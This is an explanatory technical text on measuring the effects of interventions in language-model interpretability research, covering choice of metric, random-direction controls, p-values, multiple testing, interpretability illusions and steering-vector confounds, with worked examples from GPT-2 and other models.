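The effect of an edit is the difference between a run with it and a run without it. Its size depends on what the researcher measures, so the same edit can seem large on one measure and negligible on another. Even a carefully measured effect is hard to judge on its own, because random edits also have effects.

### Measuring the change in the answer

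Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and an edit raises the logit difference by 2 on each of three invented prompts.

| Probability of the right answer | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.007 | 0.6 points | 1.99 | Still wrong |
| 0.400 → 0.831 | 43.1 points | 0.73 | Wrong to right |
| 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.9 points | 0.009 | Still right |

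Accuracy changes only in the second row. The model is at a floor on the first prompt, so far from the right answer that even a large improvement doesn't change its choice, and at a ceiling on the third. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when many components contribute to an answer, someone measuring accuracy can attribute the whole effect to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold.

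Log-probability is the logarithm of the right answer's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit, so it measures effects well when the model gives the right answer a low probability and poorly when that probability is already close to 1. In an extreme case from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires a logit increase of 9.22 but raises the log-probability by only 0.01 nats.

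Probability is bounded between 0 and 1, so when the right answer's probability is already near 0, measuring changes in it can miss a component that lowers it further. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 small on altered versions of the Mary and John sentences and restored one head's original output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Two heads in this model are known to lower the right name's score. On the altered sentences, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head (11, 10), one of these two, had an effect of −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027, but it was detected when they used logit difference instead.

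The logit difference avoids these limits, but it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for altered prompts, where the model usually favours the wrong answer. If the logit difference starts at −3, any damage that makes predictions more uniform moves it towards zero, which looks like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately helps detect this, as does a random control, since random damage should also raise the logit difference.

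KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, so it also registers changes that don't involve the two chosen answers. It is never negative and can't show whether a change is an improvement or a harm. This makes it useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces the full model, since any departure from the model counts as an error. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a circuit's logit difference can be larger than the full model's, so a circuit that maximises it may be a poor copy. Because KL is never negative, random edits have a positive average KL, and zero is the wrong baseline.

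Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, because this takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Disagreement may be more likely after strong edits. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a small image classifier with simplified versions of it while swapping internal values between images. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures of agreement gave statistically indistinguishable scores. At 50%, the score based on matching predictions was 0.674, while the score based on KL divergence was 0.578.

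### Shares of the original behaviour

Researchers often divide the logit difference after an edit by the original one, and report that an ablation left, say, 80% of the behaviour. When they restore a component in an altered prompt, the equivalent is

share recovered = (restored − altered) / (original − altered)

These percentages are easy to compare between tasks, but they become unstable when the original logit difference is small. Suppose the original logit differences on three prompts are 4, 3 and 0.1, and an edit changes them to 3.2, 2.4 and 0.5. The percentages are 80%, 80% and 500%, and their average is 220%. Dividing the average logit difference after the edit by the average before it gives 86%.

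Miller and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested the known circuit for the Mary and John task. For some prompts, the share was tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by dividing the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gave a substantially higher result. Results varied so much between prompts that Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single examples.

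One remedy is to clip each share to between 0 and 1, as Asiaee does, because simple error bounds require a limited range. Clipping removes the extreme values but introduces a bias. If an edit recovers 20% on half the prompts and −20% on the other half, the true average is zero but the clipped average is 10%. A random control needs the same clipping, or the comparison will unfairly favor the signal.

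### From attention to the answer

Editing a signal between attention heads has at least two effects worth measuring. The change in the reading head's attention shows whether that head uses the signal, and the change in the final answer shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

The size of an edit and the size of its effect can differ greatly. Suppose a head chooses among 14 tokens, and one has a score of 6 after the usual scaling while the others have scores of zero. Its attention weight is 0.97. An edit that lowers the score to 4 reduces the weight to 0.81, and lowering the score by another 2 reduces the weight to 0.36. The second reduction lowers the weight almost three times as much as the first. If the head adds twice its attention weight to the logit difference, the first edit lowers its direct contribution by 0.32. Later heads might restore 70% of that, as they did in the Chinchilla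 experiments on self-repair. The first edit would then have removed a third of the attention score but changed the final logit difference by only 0.10.

Measuring attention can also explain a puzzling effect on the model's answer. Zhang and Nanda altered the Mary and John sentences either by swapping a name or by adding random noise to the token that repeats the subject's name. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which direct the attention of the name mover heads, recovered all of the logit difference after the swap but only 49% after the noise. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After the swap, they attended to the other name just as strongly, and restoring the S-inhibition heads nearly returned their attention to normal. After the noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other, and restoring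 the same heads didn't repair this. The lower recovery therefore probably reflects damage elsewhere, and doesn't show that the S-inhibition heads matter less.

The two effects can even have opposite signs, as they did for head (9, 6), so it is best to compare the signal with random controls on both measures.

### Why one strength is not enough

A dose-response curve shows an edit's effect at a series of strengths. These invented figures are changes in the logit difference.

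| Strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average random direction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

At strength 1, neither the signal edit nor the random-direction edit has much effect, and at strength 8 their effects are almost the same. Only the strengths in between show that the direction matters. The random directions also need to be tested at a range of strengths, because their effects may start to grow just as the signal's effect levels off.

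Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain such peaks theoretically. In a simplified language model, they prove that most tokens' probabilities have a single peak, which comes at higher strengths for tokens that belong to the target concept. Over some range of strengths, the model should therefore favour the concept before its predictions collapse onto a few words. The simplified model assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, unlike in real language, but experiments on eleven language models supported the theory's predictions. The peak's position also depends on the prompt, so the same strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

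When the response changes almost linearly with steering strength, the slope is a better summary than the effect at one strength, though it holds only over the range tested. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions associated with moral concerns. For care, fairness and sanctity, straight lines explained more than 97% of the variance in the response. The slopes were 0.239, 0.191 and 0.187 respectively, so the model was most sensitive to the care direction.

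Whether a study finds an effect can depend on the steering strength. When Jung and colleagues steered stories towards or away from social events, both directions differed significantly from no steering, after correction, only at strengths 16 and 32. At strength 8 only steering away did, and at strength 4 neither did, with adjusted p-values of 0.0549. But stronger steering can also do more damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the damage to ordinary text prediction correlated at 0.819 with the length of the steering vector relative to the activation.

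### Comparing an effect with its null distribution

Suppose that ablating a signal lowers the average logit difference on 500 prompts from 3.50 to 3.02, a drop of 0.48. The researcher repeats the edit with 20 random directions, matched to the signal edit in the ways that matter, and gets these drops, in order:

−0.06, −0.03, 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.30

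All these figures are invented. The 20 values are a sample from the null distribution, the spread of effects that many random controls produce. Their mean is 0.12 and their standard deviation is 0.10. Four common methods compare the signal's effect with these values.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw excess | 0.48 − 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share that random controls reproduce | 0.12 / 0.48 | 25% |
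| Standardised distance | (0.48 − 0.12) / 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Monte Carlo p-value | (0 + 1) / (20 + 1) | 0.048 |

The raw excess keeps the original units, so a reader can see that the signal accounts for about a tenth of the logit difference beyond what a random edit removes. It doesn't show how much random edits vary.

A large share is a useful warning. If random edits reproduced 90% of an effect, most of that effect would probably be general disturbance. But a share near zero can be misleading, because random effects with opposite signs cancel. If half the random directions lowered the logit difference by 0.5 and the other half raised it by 0.5, the share would be 0%, even though half the controls had a larger effect than the signal.

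The standardised distance, or z-score, takes this variation into account. In the example just given, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 and the distance only about 1. However, a tiny standard deviation can make even a small effect look large, so a distance of 50 may mean only that the random edits hardly did anything. A distance of 3.6 also can't be converted into a probability unless the shape of the null distribution is known, and 20 draws reveal little about that shape.

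Random vectors have larger effects in some models than in others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tried to switch the language of models' answers between Chinese and English. The language directions worked better than random vectors of the same length in every comparison, but random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. The same shift towards English is weaker evidence for a language direction in those models than in one where random vectors do nothing, so each model needs its own null distribution.

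### How small can a p-value be?

The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random draws and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the signal's. If the signal were just another random direction, the 21 drops in the example would all come from the same distribution. Each would be equally likely to be the largest, so the signal would come first by luck one time in 21. That is the p-value, 0.048.

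Using k/B instead would give a p-value of zero here, which is wrong. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that a p-value of zero would mean chance could never produce the result, and no finite number of draws can show that. They also calculate how often k/B produces false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 5%, the true rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With a threshold of 1%, it is 1/21, or 4.8%, nearly five times the intended rate.

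With 20 random directions, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the effect. A drop of 0.31 would give the same p-value as a drop of 3.1, because both exceed the drop from every random direction. A researcher needs at least 99 random directions to reach 0.01 and at least 999 to reach 0.001. The raw excess and standardised distance can still distinguish effects with the same p-value.

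Adding a few draws can make a test weaker, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) discusses in general. Suppose a signal is stronger than 98% of all random directions, and the threshold is 0.05. With 19 draws, the signal must beat all of them to pass, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁹, or 68%. With 38 draws, it must still beat all of them, and the probability falls to 46%. With 39 draws, one random direction may beat it, since 2/40 is exactly 0.05, and the probability rises to 82%. Numbers such as 19, 39, 99 and 999 are therefore good choices.

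### Many prompts do not replace many directions

An experiment with random controls samples both prompts and directions. Testing more prompts measures each direction's effect more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the effects of other directions would differ.

In the invented example, the effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the effect of a single direction also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the error from prompt variation to about 0.045, and averaging over 50,000 reduces it to about 0.0045. But a researcher who tests only one random direction might have drawn the one with a drop of 0.30 or the one with −0.06, so the uncertainty about a typical random direction's effect stays at about 0.10 however many prompts they use. Testing twenty directions reduces it to about 0.02.

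Jung and colleagues generated 2,400 stories but used only one random vector. Its effect on the share of social events had p-values of 0.0072 and 0.0036 at the two highest strengths. These p-values are good evidence that this vector changed the stories, but they don't measure how often random vectors do so. Comparing the steering vector with a single random one can't give a Monte Carlo p-value below 1/2.

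A few draws can still be informative if their results agree closely. In a study of steering in multiple-choice questions, Gao and colleagues recalculated their standardised effect with each of five random vectors. With the original answer labels, it ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, so the estimate hardly depended on which vector they used. But five draws cannot give a p-value below 1/6, and they might not include a rare direction with a large effect.

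*How Far Can You Steer?* computes each 97.5th percentile from 20 draws, so the value depends almost entirely on the two largest. The paper therefore treats the number of interventions that exceed these percentiles as descriptive, not as a calibrated significance test.

### Selection and multiple tests

The p-value formula assumes that the signal had no advantage over the random directions. Choosing the signal because it had a large effect on the same prompts breaks this assumption. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, but measurement noise gives their apparent effects a standard deviation of 0.05. The five heads with the largest apparent effects will average about 0.11, while random sets of five will average about zero. The selected heads will therefore appear to have a much larger effect than the random sets.

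The solution is to choose the component, layer, strength and outcome measure on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. The researcher must not choose again after seeing the new results. In this example, the effects of the five heads would average about zero on new prompts. *How Far Can You Steer?* followed this rule. Under its strictest limit on lost ability, 23 of the 24 selected interventions still changed the intended behaviour on new questions.

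Testing many components can produce false positives even on fresh prompts. If each of 144 useless heads were compared with 20 random draws, about seven would beat all 20 by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each head needs a p-value of about 0.00035 or less, which requires at least 2,879 draws. *SteerCheck* used 320 draws because 100 could not have produced a p-value low enough to pass its corrected threshold.

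In a well-known 2009 demonstration of the problem with uncorrected tests, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Without correction for the number of components tested, some components of the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. Correction should remove these findings, but an effect can also be well above chance and still no larger than in a network with random weights. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on such a network as a further control.

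Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who wants a list of promising candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used this approach to select 129 features with a target rate of 10%. About 13 of them might be false, and because the rate is guaranteed only on average, this list could contain more. The study selected features by their association with labels, so interventions would still be needed to test whether the model uses them.

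A set of results can also be convincing when no single result is significant after correcting for multiple tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random sets is 1/101, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for 75 tests. But if the circuits were no better than random, we would expect fewer than one of the 75 to beat all 100 random sets.

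Checking results repeatedly is another form of multiple testing. A researcher who looks after every hundred prompts and stops when the effect seems clear is more likely to mistake chance variation for a real effect. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. One such method needed 102 runs to establish that restoring 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the Mary and John behaviour on average, while a simpler method needed 1,875. Both methods account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of random directions.

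### When a test finds nothing

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. In the earlier example, a signal stronger than 98% of random directions would fail a 38-draw test more than half the time. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.01, every signal fails, however strong. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against an effect unless the researcher knows the test would probably have detected it.

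*How Far Can You Steer?* tested 56 steering interventions on 64 mathematics problems each and found an average drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points. Taken separately, only 14 of the interventions had a confidence interval that indicated a drop. Counting only those 14 can be misleading, because 64 problems are too few to detect moderate losses reliably, and the other 42 interventions may also have reduced accuracy.

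To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher can decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. Intervals of −0.02 to 0.03 nats and −0.3 to 0.5 nats both include zero, but only the first is good evidence that any effect is small, because the second is too wide to rule out a large one.

### Huang's audit of head ablation

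Huang applied many of these checks to GPT-2 small. In the main task, copying, each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, using half to select heads and the other half for testing. Huang also used simple addition as an unrelated task.

The audit began with the misplaced edit described earlier, which is made after the output matrix has mixed the heads. Huang ablated all 144 heads one at a time with this method and with the correct one. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A ranking from the faulty code would have looked normal but given almost no information about the heads.

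Accuracy would have been a poor measure for both tasks, because the model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions. Huang therefore measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer, and chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the copying examples. Four were in the first two layers and one was in the last.

On the other half, ablating one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which reduces the word's typical probability by about a third. Huang compared this effect with that of 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with that of 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

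| | Selected heads | Random heads | Heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of ablating one head | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Middle 90% of random sets | – | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 to 0.098 |
| Monte Carlo p-value | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Random heads reproduce only 7% of the selected heads' effect, a raw difference of 0.383 nats. The size of this gap is more informative than the p-value, which is the smallest that 1,000 draws allow. The p-value rules out noise as the only reason the selected heads stood out, but some five heads would have ranked highest in any case. The ranking was also very stable between the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974, so a random set had almost no chance of beating the selected heads.

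The evidence that the effect was specific to copying was much weaker. Huang subtracted each set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads, so ablating them also impaired addition by about 0.27 nats. Random sets averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, and 77 of the 1,000 had a difference at least as large as the selected heads did, giving p = 0.078. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, having decided beforehand to report the result either way. Ablating the selected heads again impaired copying more than either control did, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats, with p = 0.274.

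These results don't show that the heads affect both tasks equally. Measuring the effect in log-probability may hide some real specificity to copying, because equal damage to the logits looks larger on addition. When a model gives an answer a probability close to zero, as GPT-2 did for addition, lowering its logit by 0.1 lowers its log-probability by almost 0.1. At a probability of 0.44, typical of the copying task, the same change lowers it by only about 0.056.

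The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The effects of the faulty and correct ablations were again almost uncorrelated (0.001). Ablating the selected heads did an average of 0.586 nats of damage each, compared with 0.080 for random heads, and the difference between copying and addition was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Huang set heads to zero throughout and did not repeat the tests with mean or resample ablation, so some of the damage in both models may come from the unusual replacement value.

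## When can a signal beat random controls and still not be what the model uses?

If ablating or boosting a signal has a much larger effect than making the same edits with well-matched random directions, the effect is probably not due to general disturbance. The direction matters, but perhaps for a reason that has little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour. *SteerCheck* gave one example, a truthfulness vector that often seemed to make models contradict the user whether or not the user was right.

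### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this happens when researchers patch a direction, replacing an activation's strength along it with the strength from another input. The patch can change the answer only if that strength varies between inputs and later layers respond to it, but these two properties can come from separate parts of the direction. One part, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The other part, which is dormant, would affect later layers if it changed, but it doesn't change in normal use.

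Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. They patched an equal mix of the first two, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, but ablating or boosting it has the same problem. For an input of 5, the hidden values are (5, 0, 5), and their projection onto the mixed direction is (2.5, 2.5, 0).

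| Direction edited | Values after ablation | Output | Values after boosting | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third value | (5, 0, 0) | 0 | (5, 0, 10) | 10 |
| First value | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | (10, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Second value | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Mix of first and second | (2.5, −2.5, 5) | 0 | (7.5, 2.5, 5) | 10 |

Editing the mixed direction changes the output exactly as editing the third value does. The edit copies some of the first value's variation into the second value, which is zero in every normal run. Comparing ablation with boosting doesn't reveal the problem, because the directional part is 5 and the common part is zero.

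Comparing against random directions doesn't reveal the problem either. If a layer has n hidden values and the output depends on them linearly, patching a random direction has on average 1/n of the effect of patching the whole layer. In a layer with thousands of values, a mixed direction like this one would therefore have a larger effect than almost all random ones.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads but had seemed unimportant in the earlier circuit study. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from the output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose value, when swapped between two prompts, also swaps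 the model's behaviour. The prompts differed only in the order of the names.

The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP hidden values, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
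| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes the MLP direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. From the first row alone, a reader would conclude that this direction carries almost half of the information about name order. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Every part of the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined its disconnected part as whatever the queries of the three name mover heads cannot read.

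They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed without relying on anything the layer has learned.

### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They test for it by removing a direction's disconnected part and checking whether the effect survives. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that this test also rules out directions that everyone agrees are faithful.

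In the three-value network, the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the full direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching with only the remainder raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. In this example, rescaling removes the loss and returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The mixed direction's remainder also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful direction's 1.8. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and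 colleagues' conclusion but not their argument about rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues argue more generally that a network's normal activations usually have some component in the disconnected space, because nothing in training removes it. A direction that describes those activations well will therefore often have a disconnected part too. They concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden values can turn the mixed direction into the faithful one.

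Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to need explaining. Patching the MLP direction changed which name the model chose in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that an effect this small can matter, because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three with effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

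Much of the dispute is about what the experiment is supposed to show. Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction's ability to influence the answer is a real fact about the network. The claim that GPT-2 normally sends name order through this MLP is much harder to defend, because patching the whole MLP has the opposite effect. Two signals inside the MLP could normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because they argue that directions like this one should exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

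The most useful additional controls are therefore to patch the whole component, repeat the edit in the residual stream, and repeat the search after randomising the layer's weights. If the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the edit is removed, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model doesn't use the signal. Franco and Crovella's signals are less prone to this problem because their directions come from the weights of the head that reads them, so the head can read every direction in the edit.

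### Activations the model never produces

Edits push activations outside the range in which the model normally works, and a dormant pathway is one example of this problem. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching single coordinates will eventually move activations out of the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

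Divergence of this kind is harmless if later computation is unaffected by it. If W is the matrix that reads an activation h, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the next layer receives the same input as it would without the change. Divergence can also be harmless when a later layer uses only the sign of a value and the edit changes only its size. In both cases, whether the divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that has no effect on the final answer can still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead someone studying that layer.

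The same paper gives a small example of misleading divergence. A network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Normal class A inputs activate either the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs makes the network answer A both times. In one case the first unit becomes active, as it would for a normal class A input. In the other, only the third unit becomes active, which never happens for a normal input of either class. The second edit is therefore little evidence of how the network normally recognises class A, even though it changes the answer.

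One proposed safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest blend of normal class A activations and check whether the answer is still A. In the second case, the answer is no longer A, which the paper takes as confirmation that divergence caused the change. However, the nearest blend is the midpoint between the two normal class A activations, which no normal input produces either. The network doesn't classify this midpoint as A, even though it classifies both of the original activations as A. An edit may therefore fail this test because of the blending.

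The paper also warns that an edit can seem harmless in one context and change behaviour in another. In an extended version of the network, the unusually active third unit has no effect until a context signal rises above 0.75, when the network switches to a third answer, C. Without the edit, the signal would have to reach 1 to cause that switch. Testing an edit in varied contexts can reveal such effects, but no one can test every context.

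### Checking later layers

One precaution is to measure how far an edited activation lies from normal ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether this works by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed a later layer beyond its normal values. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

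On a task that involved choosing between "he" and "she", Liu and Chen tested how well two distance measures picked out the successful edits that relied on a planted pathway. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to normal activations than edits that worked properly. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones. A cosine similarity close to 1, like those in the GPT-2 experiments on attention heads, therefore does little to rule out this problem.

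They instead examine what the edit does later in the model. They record the range of values each later MLP neuron takes in normal runs that end in the same answer. They then rerun the edited model with each of these neurons limited to its range and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. If most of it disappears, the edit probably relied on activity that doesn't normally produce the answer.

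This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It did much worse when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves each layer's activity towards similar normal activity did better in most of these cases, but it was no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen.

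Liu and Chen also found that optimisation tends to find directions that work through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when a pathway of the more visible kind was present, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through it. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a direction that used the model's own computation already existed. Directions chosen by optimisation need this kind of check more than directions derived from the model's weights.

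In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the test flagged about 30% of DAS's successful edits on subject-verb agreement when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had already found and the one or four directions of greatest variation. Hidden pathways that the test can detect therefore seem rare in ordinary edits. The test provides little evidence about hidden pathways that keep every neuron in its normal range, because it caught at most 2.6% of the successful edits that used planted pathways of this kind.

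### The answer's letter or its meaning

A steering vector can also encode the format of the answers used to build it. When Gao and colleagues built vectors for judging social norms, A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A vector meant to move a judgement from taboo to expected might only shift the model's answers from the letter A to the letter C. A vector that did either would beat a random one in the original format, so Gao and colleagues kept each vector fixed and changed how the model had to answer.

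| Format | Possible answers | What it tests | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected | Whether the vector works in the format used to build it | 4.94 |
| Reversed | A = expected, B = normal, C = taboo | Whether the effect follows the meaning when the letters change | 0.00 |
| Direct | The words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" | Whether the effect survives without letters | 5.49 |
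| Opaque | Invented words, such as "wug", defined in the prompt | Whether the effect survives when neither the letters nor the label words are possible answers | 4.71 |

To calculate these figures, Gao and colleagues measured how far each vector moved the model towards the intended answer and subtracted the effect of a random vector of the same length. They divided the average difference by its standard deviation across test items, then averaged the results over four models, three pairs of labels and five random vectors. An effect of 4.94 is almost five times the typical variation between items. Each format has its own scale, so 5.49 doesn't mean the vector moved the words more than the letters.

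The zero for the reversed format is an average of opposing effects. This format swaps the meanings of A and C, so the vector from taboo to expected, which pushes from A to C, now pushes in exactly the wrong direction. The other two vectors start or end at "normal", which is still B, so part of their push is still correct. Without standardisation, the vectors moved the model's log-probabilities by 3.19 towards the original letters and by only 0.02 towards the intended meaning. The movement towards the original letters was also larger under all four other reassignments of the letters.

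The vectors must carry more than letters, because they also worked with words and with invented words. Familiarity with the label words could explain the result with words, though. Gao and colleagues built a control vector from the bare labels, without any social situation to judge, and it moved answers in the direct format by 2.618, almost as much as the original vector's 2.845. In the other formats, its effect was at most 0.277, so familiarity with the label words doesn't explain the result with invented words.

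In a larger test that also reordered the options and used other symbols, three models followed the original letters more than the meaning, while Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more. With a different dataset of moral judgements, the four models followed the meaning more on average.

Researchers can control for this problem by testing the same vector with the answers reassigned to different letters. They can also average vectors from all six letter assignments. When Gao and colleagues did this, the averaged vector's effect tracked meaning more than letters in three of the four models, and still tracked letters slightly more in Mistral. However, the average effect in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that letters had produced much of the original effect.

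Testing a claim about what a model writes requires written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues tried published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector made both models much more likely to choose the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusal in written answers. The sycophancy vector didn't increase sycophancy in the multiple-choice test, but it raised the average sycophancy score of written answers by 1.11 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

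### Damage without the decision

A component can be necessary for a task without carrying the decision that the task requires. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to work out the time some hours before or after a given time. If a head carries the decision to add the hours, it should make the model add in a different prompt too.

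| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate five selected heads | The right answer's log-probability fell by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Predict the type of task from the selected heads' outputs | 77–91% accuracy across Qwen's tasks |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the leading head, then restore its output on the prompt's tokens | 82% of the damage from ablating that head disappeared |
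| Transfer | Move that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but a control raised its source's answer by 1.338 |

In the control for transfer, both prompts asked for the same operation, so moving the head's output between them could not switch the model from subtraction to addition. Yet this raised the score of the source prompt's answer even more. The scores of irrelevant answers in the same format also rose. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt, and it would be a mistake to call it an addition head. Comparing the transfer with no edit or a random edit would not have shown this.

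Quirke ran the transfer test on eight heads or groups of heads whose outputs on the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage, and none passed. In Llama 3, for example, restoring one head repaired all the damage its ablation had done on questions about digits, but moving its output to another prompt changed the score of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001 nats.

Where a repair works can also suggest what a component does. For Qwen's most important arithmetic head, restoring its output while the model gave the answer repaired all the damage, but restoring it while the model read the question repaired only 2%. The head seems to help produce answers in other tasks as well as arithmetic. Ablating it reduced exact answers by 9.2 percentage points on a set of arithmetic prompts and by as much as 10 points on another task.

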